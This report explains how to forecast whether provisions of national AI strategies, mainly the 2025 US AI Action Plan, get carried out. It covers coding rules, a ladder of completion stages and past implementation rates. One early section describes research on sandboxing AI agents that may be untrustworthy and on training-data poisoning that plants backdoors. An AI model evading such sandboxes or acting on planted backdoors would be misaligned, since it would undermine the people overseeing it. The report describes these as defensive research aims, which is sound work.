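# Predicting which AI safety provisions in non-binding national strategies get implemented

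## What national AI strategies are and how their provisions become government action

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, the US national strategy for artificial intelligence. The text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, contains a one-sentence recommendation to "launch a technology development program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency" (DARPA), the military research funder. DARPA is to collaborate with two civilian bodies on the programme, which is meant to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. Further steps are needed before this recommendation leads to government action.

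Many governments have published national AI strategies since about 2017. A typical strategy sets out what the government wants from AI and then lists actions for its departments, often dozens of them. A provision is an action that an observer can judge done or not done on its own. The Action Plan covers thirty topics and lists actions for each under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". When the plan came out, CSET, a centre for research on security and technology at Georgetown University, pointed out that its key proposals were only proposals and were confined to what the federal government can do with its own tools.

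### What the recommendation asks for

Interpretability is research into what happens inside an AI model and why it produces the outputs it does. The White House wanted more of it because engineers know in outline how large language models work but often cannot explain a particular output. That makes a model's behaviour hard to predict, and so hard to rely on in defence and other settings where lives are at stake.

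DARPA and the National Science Foundation have since set up a programme, AI Forge, to carry out the recommendation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, defines interpretability more broadly, as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. Some of the work it lists is interpretability in the narrow sense, such as finding which internal mechanisms cause a decision. Other work would trace a failure back through a long series of interactions without access to the model's internals, and one item is about evaluating AI systems that do scientific research. Anyone who later checks whether the government paid for interpretability will have to decide how much of this work counts.

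DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that reliably do what people intend. Examples include sandboxes that limit what an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions by itself) can access, and mechanisms that withdraw an agent's tools when it strays. Many AI safety researchers use the term more narrowly, for methods that prevent harm even from a system that is trying to get around its overseers. DARPA's sandboxing work is close to this narrower sense because it assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy.

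Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack. For example, an attacker who manipulates a very small number of training files can plant a backdoor, a flaw that appears only in circumstances the attacker has chosen. Nobody can fully check data collected from the whole internet, so DARPA wants methods that limit the damage from bad data as well as methods that detect it.

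### Which documents bind whom

A provision may sit in any of several kinds of document, which differ in who can enforce them and who can cancel them.

| Document | Legal force | Who can enforce it | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Binds agencies, and private parties where it covers them | Courts, if someone entitled to sue does so; Congress, through hearings and money | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto; courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
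| Executive order | Binds federal agencies, if the President has the power it relies on | The President, through appointees and the budget office | The same President or any later one; courts; Congress, where it delegated the power |
| Presidential memorandum | As for an executive order | As for an executive order | As for an executive order |
| Budget request | None; the President asks Congress for money | Nobody | Congress, by passing a different budget |
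| Non-binding strategy | None; the government recommends actions, mostly to itself | Nobody in law, though the White House can press its agencies | The government of the day, with no formal step |

For example, Congress used a statute, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, to tell the federal standards institute (NIST) to create a framework for managing AI risks, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). NIST published the framework in January 2023. If NIST had refused, a court could in principle have ordered it to act, but only if somebody harmed by the refusal had sued.

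*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that an executive order has the force of law only when it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the President. The White House budget office usually circulates a draft to the affected agencies, and the order commonly goes through three drafts and three rounds of comments before Justice Department lawyers check it. Agencies have therefore often argued over the wording of an instruction before the President signs it.

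Outsiders have few ways to make an agency carry out an order. The January 2025 order that commissioned the Action Plan creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and its implementation is "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning money provided by Congress (Federal Register, 2025). Such clauses are routine. People can still sue over what an agency does under an order, and Richards cites cases in which courts reviewed such actions against the governing statutes. A lawsuit is therefore much more useful for stopping an order than for getting one carried out.

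A President can easily cancel an executive order. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to post notices telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush brought the policy back in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. Congress changes orders far less often, partly because a President can veto the attempt. Richards cites one estimate that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. Congress can also make an order permanent by writing its terms into a statute, as it did with several sets of sanctions on Russia.

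A presidential memorandum differs from an executive order mainly in its title and publication rules. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, so a forecaster can treat both kinds of directive alike. The budget request is weaker because it shows only what an administration wants to pay for, and Congress writes the spending bills.

A binding order required the President's aides to write the Action Plan within 180 days, which they did, but it did not require them to carry out the plan. On the day of publication, President Trump signed three executive orders that, according to CSET, put some of the recommendations into effect. They covered permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. The order on exports gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up a programme. None of the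 three covered interpretability, which remained only a recommendation.

Whether a document is legally binding does not determine whether its provisions are carried out. In his first week in office, in January 2009, Obama signed an order meant as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes that the facility was still open fifteen years later. DARPA, by contrast, acted on the interpretability recommendation although no law required it to. Two cases cannot show how often either outcome occurs, but they are reason enough not to estimate the probability of implementation from the type of document alone.

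Five documents supply most of the evidence on how often governments carry out what they announce about AI:

- **11 February 2019:** Executive Order 13859, in which President Trump launched the American AI Initiative and gave agencies tasks on research, data and standards.
- **3 December 2020:** Executive Order 13960, on agencies' own use of AI. Trump required them, among other things, to list the AI systems they use.
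- **30 October 2023:** President Biden's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which appears in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Trump rescinded it in January 2025.
- **13 January 2025:** the UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations that the entrepreneur Matt Clifford made to the British government. Ministers published their response the same day.
- **23 July 2025:** the US AI Action Plan.

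The American orders bound agencies while they were in force, but the two plans are not binding. An implementation rate based on the orders may therefore be too high for a plan.

### The bodies involved

Seven American bodies recur in the story of these documents.

- **OSTP**, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, coordinated the writing of the Action Plan and oversees its implementation.
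- **OMB**, the Office of Management and Budget, prepares the President's budget request, releases money to agencies once Congress has provided it, and manages the drafting of executive orders.
- **GAO**, the Government Accountability Office, audits agencies for Congress. It can recommend changes but cannot compel them.
- **NIST**, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the Commerce Department and writes technical standards and guidance, most of it voluntary.
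- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the office within NIST that tests AI models and deals with the companies that make them.
- **DARPA** funds high-risk research for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War.
- **NSF**, the National Science Foundation, funds basic research, mostly at universities.

CAISI has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 and renamed it CAISI, the name used in the Action Plan. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and by mid-October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.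 Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

### From text to effect

A provision that appears only in a strategy first needs an agency willing to take it on. For the interpretability programme, that agency is DARPA. Its director or a more senior Defense Department official could have declined the work or, more likely, never started it. OSTP can ask for progress and call meetings, but it has no authority over DARPA, which answers to the Defense Secretary and the President. NSF and CAISI also had to agree to their parts, and CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary.

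A provision then needs people to carry it out. At DARPA, a programme manager designs a programme and persuades the agency's leadership to back it. Managers can end a provision at this stage without rejecting it, by assigning their staff to other work. Officials outside the agency can also reassign the staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, to report to the director of OSTP and the National Cyber Director. The move might slow CAISI's work or speed it up. Some critics in the Associated Press report fear political interference with the centre's findings, while other observers there expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

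The agency also needs legal authority and money, and a law may permit a programme without funding it. In the Action Plan, the White House named the authority to use for some provisions. The plan ties its pilots for retraining workers to two existing statutes and lists laws and funding schemes for its manufacturing provision. It gives no legal basis or sum for the interpretability recommendation. DARPA probably needed no new law, since it routinely funds research, but it still had to find the money. OMB can leave a programme out of the budget request or be slow to release funds. Congress can provide less than the President asks for or forbid the spending outright, and it can do so year after year. Richards lists a run of spending laws, the latest from 2009, that barred the use of funds for a legal unit Franklin Roosevelt had ordered in 1943.

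Once the agency has people, authority and money, it can produce an output, such as a call for proposals, a guidance document or a new office. Its lawyers and contracting staff can delay the output, the White House can ask to see it first, and a judge can block it if it breaks a statute. This step is the easiest to see from outside. For instance, the Action Plan recommends investing in automated laboratories, and the House Science Committee links that recommendation to an NSF funding call worth up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that researchers can operate remotely.

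Other people then have to use the output, and most of those who can stop a provision at this stage are outside government. DARPA can offer money for interpretability research, but universities must apply for it, and AI companies must be willing to open their models to academics. NIST's risk framework is voluntary, so it has an effect only where organisations choose to follow it. An agency can also prevent use by not publishing its work. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Officials may still read an unpublished evaluation of an AI model, but outside researchers cannot check it or build on it.

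The last step is the outcome, the change that the output was meant to bring about. For the interpretability programme, that might be an officer who can tell in advance when a model is likely to fail. No official has to approve this step, but the research may fail. DARPA says that many current methods show only that some feature of the input mattered, not what caused the decision, and that interpretability methods do not yet scale as models grow. Automated explanations may also be fluent but fail to match what the model did. DARPA could run the whole programme as planned and still leave operators no better able to predict how AI systems will behave.

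## Dividing a plan into provisions and deciding what counts as implemented

The share of a plan that a government carried out depends on how many provisions the plan contains and what an agency must do before one counts as implemented. People who have examined the Action Plan disagree on both points by enough to change the resulting rate.

### Three counts of one plan

The press release for the plan, *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), put the number of federal policy actions at "over 90". A day later, *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), an analysis from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gave 103, which is the number of bullets under the plan's "Recommended Policy Actions" headings. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of what agencies had done by 27 August 2026, also gives a total of 103.

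The 103 bullets include a duplicate. In AGORA's copy of the text, a recommendation that CAISI and others build and maintain national-security evaluations of AI appears under both frontier-model risks and biosecurity. The Wilson Center's status totals add up to 103, so its auditors apparently scored this recommendation twice.

Another tally, arranged by agency, comes to about 125 to 150, depending on how one counts collaborations. It lists the interpretability programme three times, under the Defense Department, CAISI and NSF, so one success there would count as three.

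Many bullets also contain more than one job. The bullet on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recommends reviewing investigations begun under Biden and, separately, the commission's final orders. The Labor Department is to pay for retraining, help states identify workers who have lost jobs to AI, and explain how states may use an existing fund. OSTP is to ask the public which regulations hinder AI and then work with agencies to act on the answers. If each agency did only the easiest job in its bullet, someone scoring whole bullets would find none of the three complete, while someone scoring jobs would find three of seven, or 43%.

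### Rules for splitting

A provision should have one actor, one verb and one object, as in "NIST revises the risk framework". Government drafters seldom write that way, so a forecaster needs some rules for compound sentences:

- Treat verbs joined by "and", or in separate sentences, as separate provisions. The FTC bullet becomes two rows.
- Keep verbs together when they follow one object through its life. "Build, maintain, and update" is one provision if all three verbs apply to the same evaluations.
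- Look at what comes after "to". If it is something an observer could point to, such as a data-sharing mechanism, make it the required output and treat the earlier verb as a step towards it. If it is only a direction, such as advancing interpretability, the output is the object of the main verb.
- Give a joint product one row, however many agencies share the work. Five federal bodies and their academic partners are to coordinate an AI hackathon, which is one provision.
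- Count repeated text once.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, made similar choices when they divided Trump's 2019 and 2020 executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements. In the 2019 order, Trump told OMB to publish a draft memo on regulating AI and then a final one, which the researchers counted as one requirement. He also told agencies with regulatory powers to write plans in line with the memo. The researchers counted this as one requirement too, but searched separately for the plans of 41 agencies. This kept one instruction from dominating the overall implementation rate while preserving the detail about each agency.

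Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) divided Biden's 2023 executive order into 150 requirements, some of which combine several tasks. One row of the tracker covers three NIST products: a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, a guide to writing secure software for it, and an initiative on evaluating dangerous capabilities. By the end of April 2024, NIST had published drafts of both guides and launched an evaluation challenge, but the row had a single status, "in progress". Anyone forecasting only the evaluation work would have to give it a separate row.

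Splitting bullets into separate rows gives long bullets more weight than short ones, regardless of importance. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that they weight every requirement equally in their rates, and they published their row-by-row results so that readers can look at particular items. A forecaster who records the original bullet number beside each row can regroup the rows later.

### The coding sheet

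Existing trackers supply most of the columns a forecaster needs. Lawrence and colleagues recorded each requirement's text, responsible body, deliverable, deadline, type and status. Stanford HAI's later tracker has fifteen columns, including ones for supporting bodies, related laws and any duty to consult or report publicly. The Action Plan tracker from CSET (2025) covers who is responsible, who supports them and what type of action they should take. None of the three lists a field for funding, so a forecaster should add one.

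The verb largely determines whether anyone can check the result. If an agency launches, publishes or establishes something, outsiders can usually find it. "Consider" is much weaker. NIST is to consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline, and its officials could comply by thinking about it and deciding against it. Stanford HAI lists "consider", "prioritize" and "streamline" among the words that make a task hard to track. "Convene" falls in between, because a meeting is easy to verify but is usually a means to something else. The sheet should also record qualifiers. CAISI is to publish its evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", so it could keep one private and still comply.

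Lead and supporting agencies need separate columns. By Stanford HAI's count, about a third of the Action Plan's actions have no identified lead. For example, the White House did not say which body should make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders and customers. It is better to leave the lead agency blank in these cases than to guess, since the lack of a lead may help predict whether an action is implemented.

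Lawrence and colleagues sorted requirements into three types by deadline. A time-boxed requirement has a date, an open-ended one calls for a deliverable without a date, and an ongoing one has neither a deliverable nor a date. Stanford HAI found no implementation timeline for any action in the Action Plan, so all of the plan's provisions are open-ended or ongoing.

In the fields for money and legal authority, the forecaster should enter only what the document states, and add anything found later with its date. The required output should be something an outsider could look for, such as a guideline or a call for proposals. If a provision names no such output, as with "support the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", the forecaster must either choose a stand-in and say so or leave the provision out of the implementation rate.

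A provision's implementation status also needs a date, because it can change. In late 2022, Lawrence and colleagues searched for the lists that agencies were required to publish of their AI systems, and released their findings that December. Eight of the agencies, including the Treasury, later posted a list or an explanation. The researchers think their work may have prompted some of these postings.

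Stanford HAI's tracker has three status columns, for the White House's account, the responsible agency's account and what outsiders can verify, and the three can differ. In the 2023 order, Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. The White House called this implemented in January 2024. The department's statements supported a status between "implemented" and "in progress". Stanford HAI chose "in progress" because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply and would have to keep collecting the reports.

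### What trackers mean by "implemented"

The categories in the final column differ between trackers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) defines the categories for Biden's order and covers its first 90 days.

| Tracker | Done | Partly done | No sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues | Implemented, even if late | No category | Not implemented, or not known |
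| Stanford HAI | Implemented, with evidence beyond the White House's own summary | In progress: partial, unclear in extent, or in need of continuing work | Not verifiably implemented |
| Wilson Center | Public administrative output completed | Partially implemented, or in progress | Not publicly verifiable |

These labels are not equivalent across sources. Lawrence and colleagues can count a task that never ends as implemented if there is strong evidence that the agency is doing it, whereas Stanford HAI later put such tasks under "in progress". The Wilson Center gives no rule for telling "partially implemented" from "in progress", and it labels more than half of its recommendations "partially implemented". Some may have that label only because a bullet contained two tasks and the agency did one.

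Lawrence and colleagues' rules for classifying tasks overlap. They counted a dated task as "not implemented" if no public information confirmed it, but they also allowed "not known" for dated tasks that left no public record. Of the 11 dated tasks in the 2019 order, they classed five as "not known" and only one, the agency plans, as "not implemented". Agencies had to post those plans on their websites, which seems to be why the plans were classed as "not implemented" in this case.

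The measured implementation rate can depend heavily on how provisions are categorized. In January 2024 the White House reported that 21 requirements that had fallen due under Biden's order were complete. Stanford HAI could confirm 11 as implemented and another eight as in progress. The rate was therefore 100%, 90% or 52%, depending on whose account one accepts and whether work in progress counts as implemented.

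### Why silence is not failure

An agency may have implemented a provision labeled "not publicly verifiable" without telling outsiders. This is most likely for security work. Biden's order required agencies to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, and the Department of Homeland Security released few details. Stanford HAI accepts that publishing the assessments could have helped an attacker. Even a list of the agencies that had not finished could have shown which ones were unprepared.

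The White House also reported that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, but Stanford HAI could find nothing specific to confirm it. Such a group is unlikely to be secret, so the lack of confirmation is better evidence that little had happened than it would be for secret work.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that an agency has done the work, before anyone searches for evidence, and let *v* be the probability that outsiders would see the work if it were done. If a search finds nothing, the probability that the agency did the work anyway is

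*p*(1 − *v*) / [*p*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)].

If a provision has a 50% chance of having been implemented (*p*), the effect of an empty search depends on how likely the search was to find evidence of implementation (*v*). A call for research proposals is useless unless researchers see it, so *v* might be 90%, and finding nothing lowers the probability of implementation to about 9%. For a classified assessment, *v* might be 20%, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 44%. These values of *v* are guesses, but a forecaster who scores both cases as failures is implicitly assuming that *v* is 100% for each.

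Several safety provisions of the Action Plan are closer to the classified case. Intelligence agencies are to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and CAISI is to test frontier models for national-security risks such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. Counting such provisions as not done will probably make the base rate too low. Dropping them can also bias the rate, because the remaining provisions are those that agencies can complete by publishing something. The forecaster can instead report a range. If 40 of 100 provisions are verifiably done and 30 are unverifiable, the true rate is between 40% and 70%.

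### A ladder of completion

A single word such as "implemented" hides how far a provision has got. Four rungs, each with its own test, keep the stages apart:

1. Started: an agency has taken a visible step towards the output, such as a request for information, a meeting or a draft.
2. Output issued: the thing that the provision calls for exists in final form.
3. Output in use: people outside the team that produced it are acting on it.
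4. Outcome seen: there is evidence that the output had its intended effect.

A forecaster records the highest rung that public evidence supports on a given date and marks the next one "failed" or "unknown". NIST's draft guide to securing AI data centres is still on the first rung. The Action Plan also recommends extending FAST-41, a federal scheme for coordinating permits on large projects, to data centres. The Wilson Center reports that FAST-41 has been applied to two projects, which puts the scheme on the third rung, but there is no evidence yet that permits arrive sooner.

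OMB's memo on regulating AI reached the second rung but largely fell short of the third. OMB issued it in November 2020, about 16 months late, and told agencies to post their plans by May 2021. Lawrence and colleagues found plans from only five of 41 agencies by November 2022. The researchers estimated the total of 41 themselves, because the government never published a list of the agencies covered. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan. But the health department identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four regulatory actions it was planning, so at least one agency had put the memo to real use.

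More often, nobody knows whether an output is being used. CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. The federal procurement agency has built the purchasing tools that the Action Plan recommended, but there is little evidence so far that agencies buy better AI as a result.

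"Implemented" in the Stanford trackers and "completed" in the Wilson Center's audit both correspond roughly to the second rung, so a base rate from either source measures how often provisions produce outputs. The chance of reaching the third or fourth rung must be lower.

### Two safety provisions, coded

The interpretability recommendation has a firm verb and a lead agency. By contrast, a biosecurity recommendation in the same plan has OSTP "convene government and industry actors to develop a mechanism" through which companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order can share data and spot suspicious customers. Such customers could use the material to build a pathogen. Under the splitting rules, each bullet is one provision. The biosecurity provision requires the mechanism itself, so a meeting would only begin implementation.

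| Field | Interpretability programme | DNA customer screening |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | Launch | Convene, in order to develop |
| Lead agency | DARPA | OSTP |
| Supporting agencies | CAISI, NSF | None named |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Money | None stated | None stated |
| Legal authority | None stated | None stated |
| Type | Open-ended | Open-ended |
| Required output | A research programme | A data-sharing mechanism |
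| Started | DARPA announces its intention or asks for ideas | OSTP meets the companies |
| Output issued | Researchers can apply for money | Companies can join the mechanism |
| Output in use | Funded teams do the research | Companies check customers through it |
| Outcome seen | Operators can better predict when a model will fail | Companies stop customers they would otherwise have served |

The forecaster can write a question for any rung, but the second is usually the best to start with because it is the easiest to check. The plan sets no deadlines, so the forecaster also has to choose one, preferably the same for every provision. The deadline can change the answer. OMB issued its memo 21 months after Trump signed the 2019 order, so a question with a one-year limit would have resolved "no" and one with a two-year limit "yes".

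If the deadline is two years after publication, the question for the interpretability programme could be "Will DARPA or a partner agency publish, between 23 July 2025 and 23 July 2027, a call for proposals for a new DARPA-led programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness?" It resolves "yes" if the call appears on an agency's website, researchers outside government can apply, and all three subjects are among the stated aims. Renaming an existing programme does not count. If the government later cancels the programme, the answer remains "yes", because the provision was to launch one. AI Forge is the obvious candidate for meeting these criteria.

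For the biosecurity provision, the question could be "Will public evidence show, by 23 July 2027, that companies making nucleic acids can share information about suspicious customers through a mechanism developed in talks that OSTP convened?" A statement from a federal agency or from two of the companies that the mechanism is operating would be enough, but a meeting, a request for information or a draft would not. A system that the companies built without OSTP would not count either, although it might protect the public just as well. The Wilson Center had found no such mechanism by late August 2026, but noted that some of the work may not be public.

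Requiring "public evidence" makes the second question easier to resolve clearly, but it lowers the probability of a yes. If a forecaster thinks the mechanism has a 30% chance of existing by the date, and a two-in-three chance of becoming known to outsiders if it does exist, the forecast should be 20%.

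## How often past AI directives were carried out

Outside reviews of government AI directives have found anywhere from 7% to 100% of the provisions done. The AI Action Plan was at 7% after thirteen months. The 100% figure covers thirteen requirements of Biden's 2023 order that GAO, the auditor for Congress, chose partly because they had clear deliverables. A forecaster needs a base rate, which is the share of comparable past provisions that agencies carried out, so the choice of comparison can determine the forecast.

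### The directives of 2019 and 2020

Lawrence and colleagues searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had met the 45 requirements in Trump's two orders and the AI in Government Act. They confirmed that agencies had met 12 of them, or 27%. (Their text gives 11, but their percentages only add up with 12.) Agencies had failed to meet another seven by the deadline. The researchers could not determine from public sources whether agencies had met the remaining 26. If agencies had met all 26, the rate would have been 84%.

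The 26 requirements whose status was unknown may not have been carried out. In the 2020 order, Trump told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal hiring rules, to list the programmes that rotate staff between agencies and to report on how they could spread AI expertise. Lawrence and colleagues could not tell whether OPM had done so. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of 23 civilian agencies, OPM made the list only after asking agencies for information in June 2023, so it had not yet met the requirement when Lawrence and colleagues checked. It published the list in February 2024, more than three years after the order. We can't generalise from one case to the other 25, but I would not assume that most of them had been carried out.

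The results also differ by document. The paper's percentages correspond to 9 of 23 requirements in the 2019 order, 2 of 16 in the 2020 order and 1 of 6 in the Act. The Act is the only statute of the three, and agencies missed all four of its deadlines. OPM, for example, had until July 2022 to create a job category for federal AI workers but had still not done so in May 2024, when GAO last checked. OMB had until October 2021 to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, and had met most of that requirement by May 2024.

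Two of the requirements applied to many agencies. The 2019 order called for agencies to post plans for regulating AI, and only five of 41 (12%) had done so. The 2020 order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and the compliance rate depends heavily on which agencies should have published one. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 52 (24%) had their uses in a published inventory. Many of the others may have had no AI to report, and nobody had told them whether they should say so. Lawrence and colleagues therefore looked separately at 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, and 26 of them (53%) had an inventory.

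Some agencies produced incomplete inventories. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory left out the facial recognition system that border officers use to check travellers, although the border agency had a public website about the system. A year later, 20 of the 23 agencies in GAO's review reported AI uses, but only five gave complete information about each use.

GAO also counted how many agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, such as preparing an inventory, planning to update it and planning for any powers to regulate AI. Of 23 agencies, ten had met all of their requirements, twelve had met some and one was exempt, which gives a rate of 45% among the 22 agencies with requirements. The rate per requirement could be much higher, because missing one requirement is enough to fail this test. For example, an agency with three requirements and an independent 77% chance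 of meeting each would meet all three only 46% of the time.

A directive can be counted as completed because of a later President's order. Trump's 2020 order required OMB to post a public roadmap of the AI guidance it intended to write. In July 2024, GAO closed its recommendation on the roadmap because Biden's 2023 order gave OMB a list of tasks with dates.

### Biden's 2023 order

In its 90-day check of Biden's order, Stanford HAI confirmed that 11 of the 21 requirements then due (52%) were complete. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* puts the confirmed total at 180 days at 49 of 69 (71%). The White House had reported all the requirements complete both times. Agencies may have finished some of the earlier tasks between the two checks, so the rise doesn't show that the later tasks were easier.

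These rates cover less than half of the order's 150 requirements. The other 81 were not due by day 180, and they include all those without a deadline, which are the most like a strategy's provisions. Stanford HAI last updated the status of each requirement in June 2024, and Trump rescinded the order the following January. At 90 days, the White House claimed to have completed ten requirements that were undated or not yet due, and Stanford HAI confirmed four. But the White House had picked those ten because it had something to report, so 40% is not a usable base rate for undated tasks.

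GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that agencies had fully met all 13 requirements that the auditors selected. Each was due by the end of March 2024, had a clear deliverable, and mattered across government for managing AI or hiring people to work on it. Several required little more than a meeting or a decision. The White House had to set up an AI council and a task force, and OPM had to "consider" a faster way of appointing staff. The auditors also accepted late work. The federal procurement agency issued its framework for approving new technologies on 27 June, almost three months after the cutoff.

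The sample of 13 is also small. If agencies generally met 90% of such requirements, they would still meet all 13 about a quarter of the time. I would read the result as a very high rate for easy, dated tasks rather than 100%.

Agencies complied much more often with a later requirement for plans. In 2024 OMB told them to publish either a plan for complying with its new AI rules or a statement that they did not use AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of large agencies had done so by October 2024, compared with the 12% that had posted plans under the 2019 order. Both sets of plans were due while Biden was President, so a change of administration does not explain the gap.

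That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the 12% covers 41 agencies, including many small regulators, while the 86% covers 35 large agencies. But 24 major departments and agencies appear in both counts, including all five that had posted the earlier plans. Compliance in this group rose from about a fifth in 2022 to 100% in 2024, so most of the improvement looks real.

The rate also depended on the deadline used. Of the 35 agencies, 22 (63%) published on time and another eight did so within weeks, so a forecaster who allowed an extra month or two would have seen a rate of 86%. Publishing a plan was only a first step. Of the 42 agencies of all sizes that filed one, 14 specified safeguards for generative AI and nine explained how they were putting them into practice.

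ExecutiveGov's *New GAO Report Identifies 94 AI Requirements for Federal Agencies* describes a later GAO review of the government-wide requirements in current laws, orders and guidance. This list is longer than the one auditors had before, and it would make a good denominator for the next count of how many requirements were carried out.

### The AI Action Plan after thirteen months

According to the Wilson Center, agencies had completed a public output for seven of the AI Action Plan's 103 recommendations by 27 August 2026. They had partially implemented 54 and were working on nine. The center's auditors could not verify progress on the other 33.

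The Wilson Center concludes that a majority of the recommendations have made progress, which is true if partial implementation counts. The plan's implementation rate is 7% counting only completed recommendations, 59% including partially implemented ones, and 68% including any with visible progress. The completion rate is uncertain because 33 recommendations are unverifiable. If agencies had completed all of them, it would be 39%.

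Departments made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document or taking a similar step. OSTP published a request for public comments on rules that hinder AI, and the Labor Department published a framework for AI literacy. Agencies made less progress where they needed construction, money from Congress, sustained cooperation with each other, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. The Commerce Department set up a programme to promote packages of American AI abroad and received 78 applications, but had not publicly named any priority packages by the cutoff. The Energy Department chose four federal sites for data centres, but the auditors found no completed data centre that they could attribute to the plan.

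This record is an imperfect guide to non-binding strategies for two reasons. Some of the most visible progress, on exports and data-centre permits, had a binding executive order behind it. Some work had also started before the plan was published. For example, the Energy Department had identified 16 possible data-centre sites in April 2025, three months earlier. This matters a lot for judging whether including something in the plan makes it more likely to happen, though not for predicting only whether it will happen.

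Lists of achievements are less useful than the audit because they leave out the recommendations on which nothing happened. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*, for example, describes programmes that agencies launched in the plan's first year, including a military AI platform with more than 1.5 million users. That figure is good evidence that people use the platform, but nobody can calculate an implementation rate from a list of launches.

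### The same cybersecurity order, counted twice

Executive Order 14028 is about cybersecurity rather than AI. Biden signed it in 2021 after attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many federal agencies used. GAO examined the order in two ways.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that the lead agencies had fully completed 49 of 55 "leadership and oversight" requirements nearly three years after the executive order. Five were partially complete and one did not apply, which makes the completion rate 91% (49 of 54). According to the full report, GAO's *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024), the auditors reduced 115 provisions to 55 requirements by dropping those that did not call for government-wide leadership or oversight and merging those that depended on each other. The remaining requirements were mainly for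 three central bodies (OMB, NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency) to issue guidance, set standards and help other agencies.

GAO made five recommendations for completing the unfinished work. In three of them, GAO asked OMB to show that it had worked out costs or resources with the agencies that would have to act. By November 2024, the cybersecurity agency had published the list of critical software that GAO wanted, but OMB had supplied no evidence on any of its three recommendations.

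Results were very different at the agencies that had to follow the order's requirements. One of the order's aims was better event logging, which records activity on computer systems so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. In August 2021, OMB issued a memo that defined levels of logging and gave agencies two years to reach the highest. GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) reports that three of 23 agencies (13%) did so. Seventeen were still at the lowest level, which OMB calls "not effective".

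Agencies did better on other parts of the same order. Sixteen of the 23 reported that software for detecting attacks covered at least 80% of their devices, and all 23 had substantially completed the preparation steps in a standard incident response playbook. Agencies attributed their difficulties to staff shortages, technical problems with logging and limits on sharing threat information. Central bodies can finish nearly everything a President asks them to write while the agencies that must act on it fall far short.

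### The base rates side by side

The table gives the strictest "done" figure from each count. "Public" means the counters relied on evidence outsiders can find. "Internal" means they could also examine agency documents and interview officials.

| Who counted, and as of when | What they counted | Binding? | Deadlines? | Evidence | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, November 2022 | Requirements in two Trump orders and one Act | Yes | Some | Public | 12 of 45 (27%) |
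| Lawrence and colleagues, November 2022 | Agencies that posted a plan for regulating AI | Yes | Yes | Public | 5 of 41 (12%) |
| Lawrence and colleagues, November 2022 | Known AI users with a published inventory | Yes | Yes | Public | 26 of 49 (53%) |
| GAO, December 2023 | Agencies that met all of their own AI requirements | Yes | Some | Internal | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Stanford HAI, day 90 | Requirements of Biden's AI order then due | Yes | Yes | Public | 11 of 21 (52%) |
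| Stanford HAI, day 180 | Requirements of Biden's AI order then due | Yes | Yes | Public | 49 of 69 (71%) |
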